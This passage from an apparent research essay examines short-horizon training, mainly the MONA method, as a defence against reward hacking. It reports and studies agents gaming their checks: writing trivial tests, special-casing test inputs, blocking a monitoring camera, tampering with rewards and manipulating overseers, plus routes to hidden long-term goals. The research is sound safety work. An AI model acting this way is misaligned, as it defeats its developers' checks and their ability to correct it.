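Even with these caveats, the growth is very large. The horizon rose by a factor of about 20 from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, counting a work week as 40 hours. If agents couldn't correct mistakes, this would require errors per hour of human work to fall by about the same factor, but if they can, only uncorrected errors need to fall that much. In its original paper, METR attributes the growth mainly to agents being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, so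 closed-loop correction probably accounts for part of it.

However, the developers of these agents trained them with RL on outcomes, which can build foresight into the base policy, so they are not examples of immediate-reward tilting. Their success on week-long tasks shows that an agent can choose one step at a time and still perform well over the long term, but not that a score covering only the present step would be enough. A direct test would take a model without outcome training, tilt it on immediate reward and run it on the same tasks.

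The uneven pattern of progress fits the idea that outcome training matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's update did worse on tasks requiring judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks are hard to use for RL, but they also give an agent little feedback while it works, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of outcome training from the effect of feedback during the task.

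### Whether long runs become incoherent

An agent that pursues a distant goal has to keep its actions consistent over many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this through the kinds of mistakes that models make. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias. The researchers define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

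In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions wherever it could be measured. Harder questions take longer, but the difference also appeared among runs on the same question. The longer half was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

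Larger models were not always more coherent. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

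One explanation in the paper is that variance builds up unless something corrects it. If each action adds an independent error of typical size 1, the total after 100 actions is typically about 10, as in the random walk. An agent that removes half of its accumulated error before each action keeps the total near 1.2, however long it runs. Averaging several answers reduced variance in the experiments, but an agent usually can't average its actions because it can't reset its environment and try again.

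These results count against the idea that long reasoning automatically produces steady goal pursuit, but they are weaker evidence that agents can't pursue long-term goals. Incoherence describes only the errors, so a very capable agent can score high on it. For a single test that an agent either passes or fails, incoherence equals one minus the failure rate, so an agent that fails one run in ten scores 90%, compared with 10% for an agent that fails nine in ten.

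It is also unclear whether longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer because it is already lost. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length is not the main cause. The tasks also had clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues expect that with a badly specified training objective, bias could come to dominate as models improve, and those agents would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal.

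Goal drift is a different problem, in which an agent gradually moves away from the goal it was given. Chen and colleagues list it among the typical failures on long tasks, along with forgetting earlier decisions and declaring unfinished work complete. A measure based on final results can't identify drift reliably, because it looks like bias if the agent drifts the same way in every run and like variance if the direction changes between runs. Self-conditioning is one plausible mechanism, since a small departure from the goal becomes part of the context for every later choice. Sinha and colleagues connect self-conditioning to earlier findings that larger models' personalities change more over long conversations.

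A fixed external score, such as a test suite, can limit drift because it stays the same even if the agent's description of the task changes. But it limits drift only in what it measures. If the tests measured only speed, an agent asked to make a program faster without changing its output could keep every edit that saves time, including those that change the output.

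## Training agents on short horizons on purpose

When a score leaves out something that matters, an agent can earn a high reward in a way its developers never wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Some hacks take a single step, such as special-casing a test's exact input. Farquhar and colleagues worry more about multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return. The earlier example of a model that writes easy tests for its own code is a multi-step hack, because the easy tests earn reward only once the code passes them. An agent that learns only from immediate reward has no incentive to set up such a hack, so some safety researchers want to train agents on short horizons deliberately.

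The case for training on short horizons assumes that people can judge one action more reliably than a long sequence, and that single-step hacks usually do less damage than multi-step ones. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with its own evaluation, and developers can choose a step small enough to limit its effects. A long plan can lead into situations that no person has seen, where nobody knows whether the score still measures what it should. Developers usually fix reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and correcting the reward, which works only as long as someone can notice it.

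### Ngo's case against myopic training

An agent trained only on immediate reward would learn little about long tasks, so most proposals for myopic training add approval from an overseer, who rates how much an action is likely to help later before seeing the outcome. Richard Ngo criticized such proposals in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), which Farquhar and colleagues credit for one of their remaining worries.

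One of Ngo's objections is that approval is much harder to provide than reward. AlphaGo's developers only had to specify what counts as winning at Go, and the program worked out which moves led to a win. Ngo estimates that having to rate every move in advance would have added years or decades to the project. The same problem arises when an agent sends an email. An overseer in myopic training has to judge the email before anyone answers it, whereas in ordinary RL the developer can wait for the reply and reward the agent then, and training passes the credit back to the email.

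Ngo also argues that myopic training need not produce myopic reasoning. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the optimal Q-value, the return an agent can expect from an action if it acts as well as possible afterwards. In the parser example, the rewrite then earns an approval of 10 immediately and the special case earns 1. Myopic training on these ratings favours the same choice as ordinary RL on the test results. An agent that thinks about long-term consequences will do well under either, so myopic training does not discourage it from thinking that way.

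The equivalence also works in reverse. Any approval function M is the optimal Q-value for some reward function:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ = 1, and the rewrite and running the tests at the next step each have an approval of 10. The formula then gives the rewrite a reward of 10 − 10 = 0 and the test run a reward of 10, as in the original example.

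The equivalence fails if an agent can tamper with its own training, for example by raising its reward signal at certain steps. Ordinary RL would teach the agent to seek out those steps, while myopic training would teach it at most to tamper once it reached them. Ngo accepts this difference but doubts that it matters much, because an agent is unlikely to discover such tampering by chance, and one that tampers on purpose already has the kind of goal that developers wanted to prevent.

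Ngo's last objection is that an agent could manipulate an overseer who looks far enough ahead. In his example, an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, planning to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed prediction would contain the propaganda, which might persuade the overseer to rate the opening more highly. An overseer who can't predict in that much detail is safe from the propaganda, but also can't judge, months before a rocket is assembled, which bolts it needs.

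### Errors in approval and errors in reward

In a reply to the essay, Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, agreed that myopic training is unlikely to produce myopic reasoning and that having to predict consequences handicaps the overseer. But Shah argued that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour earn a high reward, while small errors in approval probably won't lead to catastrophic behaviour being approved. In a well-known example, an RL agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person who had to approve each action would not have approved of the circling.

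The difference comes from how far an error can spread. Suppose a faulty scoring program reports 1,000 passing tests whenever an agent edits a certain settings file and then runs the test suite. Ordinary RL credits the edit with the 1,000, so the agent learns to make it. Under myopic training, the edit earns only the overseer's approval, which is 0 if the overseer sees no use for it. If the overseer mistakenly gives it 2, the agent prefers it only when every other option earns less than 2. The myopic agent would still exploit the fault if it found the file already edited, because the exploit would then take one step.

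Ngo was not persuaded, arguing that an overseer who approves of whatever seems likely to collect the most berries would also approve of gaining power, since power helps with collecting berries. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would object. Ngo replied that an equally attentive overseer could also correct a reward.

Another participant in the discussion argued that a dangerous policy would need a separate approval for each step. Ngo replied that these approvals are not really separate, because the overseer judges them all by the same long-term aim.

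Shah and Ngo eventually agreed on where they disagreed. Ngo thinks an overseer can only give a capable agent useful approval by predicting the outcomes of its actions, in which case observing the outcomes would be better. Shah thinks people often judge actions by habits and rules of thumb, and that an overseer could be more capable than the agent, for instance with help from other AI systems that debate each action.

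The equivalence argument is correct, but it applies to a flawed reward only if the overseer's approval includes the value of the exploit. An overseer who does not foresee the exploit gives no credit for the steps that set it up, and one who does can refuse to approve them. The safety benefit therefore depends on the overseer not simply predicting the flawed score.

### Other ways an agent could become far-sighted

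*Non-myopia stories*, an essay that collects arguments from several researchers, describes six ways an agent might come to care about the future even though its training rewards only the present. It defines a myopic agent as one that cares about nothing beyond the current training episode. Its main example is an AI that earns a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day.

One of the six is close to Ngo's argument. Suppose a programmer rates each feature that an agent adds to a company's software by guessing how many new users it will attract. The agent can score well by making the same forecast and choosing features accordingly. Each episode covers only one feature, but the training has taught the agent to plan for the company's growth.

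Selection among agents can also produce far-sighted behaviour. Suppose a developer trains 100 stamp collectors in parallel on their daily rewards, and every 50 days replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. A collector that gives up a few stamps today to get many more next week loses reward today but is more likely to be copied. *Non-myopia stories* cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding this kind of outer loop sometimes produced far-sighted behaviour.

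Ordinary development has a weaker version of the same effect. A developer who tries 16 myopic training setups and keeps the one that does best on long tasks is applying best-of-16 selection to long-run performance. That is only 4 bits of selection, and the essay leaves open whether such tuning is enough to matter.

Long-term goals might also be simpler to learn. "Collect stamps" is a shorter instruction than "collect stamps until midnight", so training might produce the first goal even though both earn the same reward. A language model could pick up long-term goals by imitating a far-sighted person or character from its training text.

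The remaining two routes are more speculative. An agent might cooperate with earlier and later versions of itself, or it might pursue the training goal for now so that training doesn't change a different long-term goal it holds. One reader ranked all six routes, with the simplicity of long-term goals first and these two last, and the essay's author found the order reasonable. Another reader pointed out that Krueger and colleagues had shown an agent that learned Q-values sometimes cooperating with its past self without an outer selection loop. The essay's author had not known of any such demonstration.

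### What MONA optimizes

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, it maximizes:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

Only the approval term in this sum accounts for the future. Farquhar and colleagues call this foresight through reward, as opposed to the foresight that ordinary RL gains by passing later rewards back to earlier actions. The agent may still find plans that no person would carry out, such as ones that require enormous speed, but it earns approval only for actions whose value the overseer can see.

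The paper's main theorem identifies an agent's incentives using a diagram with arrows from each action to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training that action. In ordinary RL, each action affects the next situation, which affects the one after that, and every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later situations. With MONA, the chain stops at the immediate reward and the approval. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is, but not to set up a later exploit.

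The theorem describes what training rewards, but an agent could still hack over several steps for other reasons. For example, each step towards a hack might happen to look best to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge a worry, which they trace largely to Ngo, that an agent might reason about its own goals while working and take a single action that commits its later selves to a plan. MONA would not reward this, but the behaviour might arise alongside other traits that training favours.

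A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean less reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. For example, one path could give rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other −1, 10 and −100. The one-step agent takes the first path because 1 is more than −1, and it happens to reach the 100. The two-step agent takes the second path because its first two rewards add up to 9 rather than −9, and it then loses 100 on the third step.

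How capable a MONA agent can become depends on its overseer. If the overseer's approval equals the optimal expected future return, the agent learns an optimal policy. If it equals the future return that a human expert would get, the agent does at least as well as the expert, by the policy improvement argument. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol illustrates the drawback of relying on an overseer's foresight. The move first looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

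Because of this drawback, they did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, whose reward hacks people could usually detect and correct. They intended it for much more capable agents, or for cases where even rare undetected failures would be unacceptable.

### Writing the tests and then the code

Their most realistic experiment is the two-step test-writing task. The agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for each problem before it writes the code. Another copy of Gemini scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the code is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

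The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose the agent could write either trivial or thorough tests, all valid and correct, and its code would pass all of the trivial tests but 70% of the thorough ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with 1.1 for trivial tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, while MONA credits it with 0.1 in both cases.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary RL and ten with MONA, using the same scores. The ordinary RL agents earned more of the reward they could see, but their code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests not used in training. The MONA agents' code did much better on those tests.

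The two agents began to differ before the exploit was obvious. On one problem, they had to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent tested it almost entirely on single words, while the MONA agent also tried sentences, single letters and a blank space. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent often repeated one trivial test ten times. On a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote a function that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent sorted the list.

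Both kinds of agent tried the exploit during training, so MONA's advantage did not come from failing to discover it. The MONA agent's score did not reward test coverage, so its better tests probably reflect a habit that the base model already had and that MONA did not train away.

The experiment has two limitations. Gemini already solved such problems well, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. Some of the improvement may be the model learning to ignore that instruction. The experiment also has only two steps, so it can't test whether approval is enough to guide an agent through a long task.

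MONA also did nothing to prevent single-step hacks. In some runs, the agent wrote code that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code, not the short horizon, removed the incentive to do this.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a much simpler task that allows longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step, for up to 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The researchers want the agent to deliver one box and stop. But the agent can deliver both boxes and earn twice as much if it first pushes one in front of the camera to block its view.

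Farquhar and colleagues generated approval by working out the best policy for the task they intended and calculating the future return from every situation under that policy. They added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They also varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps of real reward the agent takes into account before relying on approval. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon as long as the episode is ordinary RL.

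With accurate approval, the one-step agent learned to deliver a single box. As the horizon grew, agents increasingly learned to block the camera, because longer horizons included the reward for the second box. Noise in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, and a longer horizon restored its performance. Even when the approval was very noisy, there was a horizon at which agents performed well without blocking the camera.

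Noise hurts the one-step agent because the penalty per step is small. An action that brings the agent one step closer to finishing is worth only 0.01 more than a wasted move. If the ratings of the resulting situations have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, the better action gets the higher rating just 50.3% of the time. A longer horizon helps because it can include the reward of 1 for delivering a box, which does not depend on the overseer's ratings.

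Agents without any approval avoided the exploit better than agents with very noisy approval, so very noisy approval can be worse for safety than none. However, the agents without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

In a version where the exploit was harder because the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, the researchers could extend the horizon further before the exploit appeared. To take advantage of this, a developer would need to know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, which is rarely possible outside a toy problem.

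The results also held for neural networks trained with PPO. Averaged over ten trials, ordinary PPO agents learned to block the camera, while MONA agents learned the intended behaviour. MONA training also removed the exploit from a network that initially always used it. In these experiments the approval rewarded the intended behaviour, whereas the test-writing score neither rewarded nor penalised coverage.

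### Why approval has to ignore outcomes

One way to automate approval is to let a copy of the model finish the task and score the result. In the test-writing task, a frozen copy could write code for each proposed set of tests, and its score could serve as the approval. Trivial tests would then earn more approval than thorough ones because the copy would pass them more easily, so the agent would have the same incentive to write trivial tests as when it wrote the code itself in a later step.

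Farquhar and colleagues observed this in another two-step task, about loan applications. Ordinary RL learned an unwanted strategy and MONA did not, but MONA with approval from a frozen copy also learned one.

They list six ways to produce approval, starting with the safest:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help them do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next.
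3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast for the overseer.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses that result.
6. The overseer waits for the real outcome and passes the rewards back, which is the same as ordinary RL.

Approval further down the list contains more information about what will really happen, so it can teach the agent more, but it also gives more credit to exploits. A prediction market could do this even when no real outcome is observed, because traders might notice that an action sets up an exploit and predict a high score without explaining why. Farquhar and colleagues expect the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness to be the right choice in many cases.

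Many of the scorers that help language agents look ahead are closest to the bottom of this list. The Q-value models and prefix scorers described earlier learn from how real or simulated episodes turned out. If the reward has an exploitable flaw, an accurate Q-value includes the gain from exploiting it. Using such a score one step at a time would keep the optimization myopic in form but lose most of MONA's protection.

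Ngo proposed a compromise called semi-myopia, in which the overseer watches the whole episode and then rates each action separately. This makes the overseer's job easier, but Ngo acknowledges that it also makes manipulation easier. If the early actions mislead the overseer about the final result, the overseer will reward all of them.

A more limited compromise is to let the overseer see only the immediate result of an action. In a discussion of MONA, Shah recommended this for agents that operate a computer, to catch simple errors such as clicking the wrong link. He expects the overseer to sometimes approve a wrong click but then approve going back, making the agent somewhat inefficient but still useful.

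### Learning the approval

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from an exact calculation that no one could make for a realistic task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another did the same for the exploit, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

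| Method | Used the exploit | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files that the original team released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the full training. Only the last row comes from new training. The learned approval prevented the exploit, but the agent failed at the task most of the time.

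Training was very short. The best run with learned approval lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to use the exploit. Longer training might teach it the task, the exploit, or both. The result is therefore weak evidence about safety, and it doesn't show how much learned approval would reduce capability after proper training.

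Using these classifiers as an overseer is also difficult because they must be trained on examples that someone has already labelled as exploits. MONA's main attraction, however, is that it should work when nobody can recognize exploits.

### Training on one paragraph at a time

Short-horizon training can also improve performance when reward hacking isn't the concern. In *Breaking the Long Horizon* (November 2026), Xu, Hao and colleagues trained language models to write long reports one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model writes eight candidates that continue the same earlier text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each candidate on how well it follows the outline, fits that text and addresses the question. Training then favours the candidates that score above the group's average, without using later paragraphs.

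The researchers compared this with a single reward for the finished report, using GRPO in both cases. They also tested best-of-8 on the untrained model with the same scoring criteria. The table shows overall scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports.

| Model | Untrained | Best-of-8 | Whole-report reward | Paragraph rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
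| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 35.9 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 31.2 |

Paragraph rewards did best with all three models. Human judges also preferred the resulting reports, ranking them 1.84 on average, against 2.41 for the whole-report method and 2.72 for the untrained model. (These ranks add up to more than 6, the total for a strict ranking of three reports, so the exact scale is unclear.) The human preference matters because Gemini provided the scores in both training and testing, which could have favoured reports that Gemini happens to score highly over better ones. Switching to a Qwen evaluator did not change the order of the methods.

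Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to how each method assigns credit. With one reward for the whole report, a good paragraph gets a low reward if the others are bad. If the scores of six paragraphs vary independently and by the same amount, each paragraph accounts for only a sixth of the variance in the total score. Rewarding each paragraph separately removes the noise from the other five, but it also ignores any effect a paragraph has on later ones.

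To separate the content of the rewards from their timing, the researchers also scored individual paragraphs but credited every paragraph with the total. With Qwen3-8B, this version scored 34.2, compared with 33.4 for the whole-report reward and 35.6 for separate paragraph rewards. No version credited a paragraph with its own score plus the scores of later paragraphs, as ordinary RL would. The results favour crediting each paragraph with its own score over crediting it with the total, but they don't show whether later scores would have added useful information.

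The paragraph scores partly reflected the whole report, because they included how well each paragraph followed the outline and fit the earlier text. The model received the outline in advance, so much of the planning was already done. Without the score for fitting the earlier text, the overall result for Qwen3-32B fell from 38.8 to 36.0, the same as with a whole-report reward.

Step size also mattered. In a separate comparison with Qwen3-8B, dividing a report into six segments gave the best score, 37.0, compared with 34.3 for two segments and 33.6 for ten. A score for a very small segment may not reflect how the report fits together.

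Short-horizon training lost no capability in this setting and was faster. It reached its target in 4.4 hours, while the whole-report method had not settled after 5.6. However, the setting favours short-horizon training because a reader can judge a paragraph as soon as it is written. In a large program, the value of an early edit may not be clear until after many later edits.

### Training compared with tilting at run time

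These experiments change what a model learns, whereas tilting at run time starts from a model that has already learned its habits, so MONA's incentive theorem doesn't carry over directly. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on whole episodes and it learns to write trivial tests 90% of the time. If the developer then tilts it on a score that rates trivial and thorough tests equally, the agent still writes trivial tests 90% of the time, however small β is, because the score neither encourages nor discourages the exploit.

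Approval can reverse the habit if it favours thorough tests. With an advantage of 1 for thorough tests, tilting lowers the share of trivial ones from 90% to 77% at β = 1, and to 6% at β = 0.2. Repeated small training updates can add up to a hard tilt and remove an old habit, as they did with the camera exploit, but a gentle tilt at run time may leave most of the habit in place.

The capability results don't transfer directly either. MONA agents and the report writers performed well on one-step scores, but those scores included some foresight from an overseer or an outline. The agents also started from language models that had learned from text by people who plan ahead. So their success is not evidence that a score limited to immediate reward would be enough.

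The same scoring criteria can have different effects in training and at run time. With Qwen3-8B, best-of-8 at run time gained 5.3 points over the untrained model, and training on paragraph rewards gained 6.1. With Qwen3-32B, best-of-8 gained only 0.1 points, while training gained 3.0. The larger model's run-time result alone would have made the scores look nearly useless.
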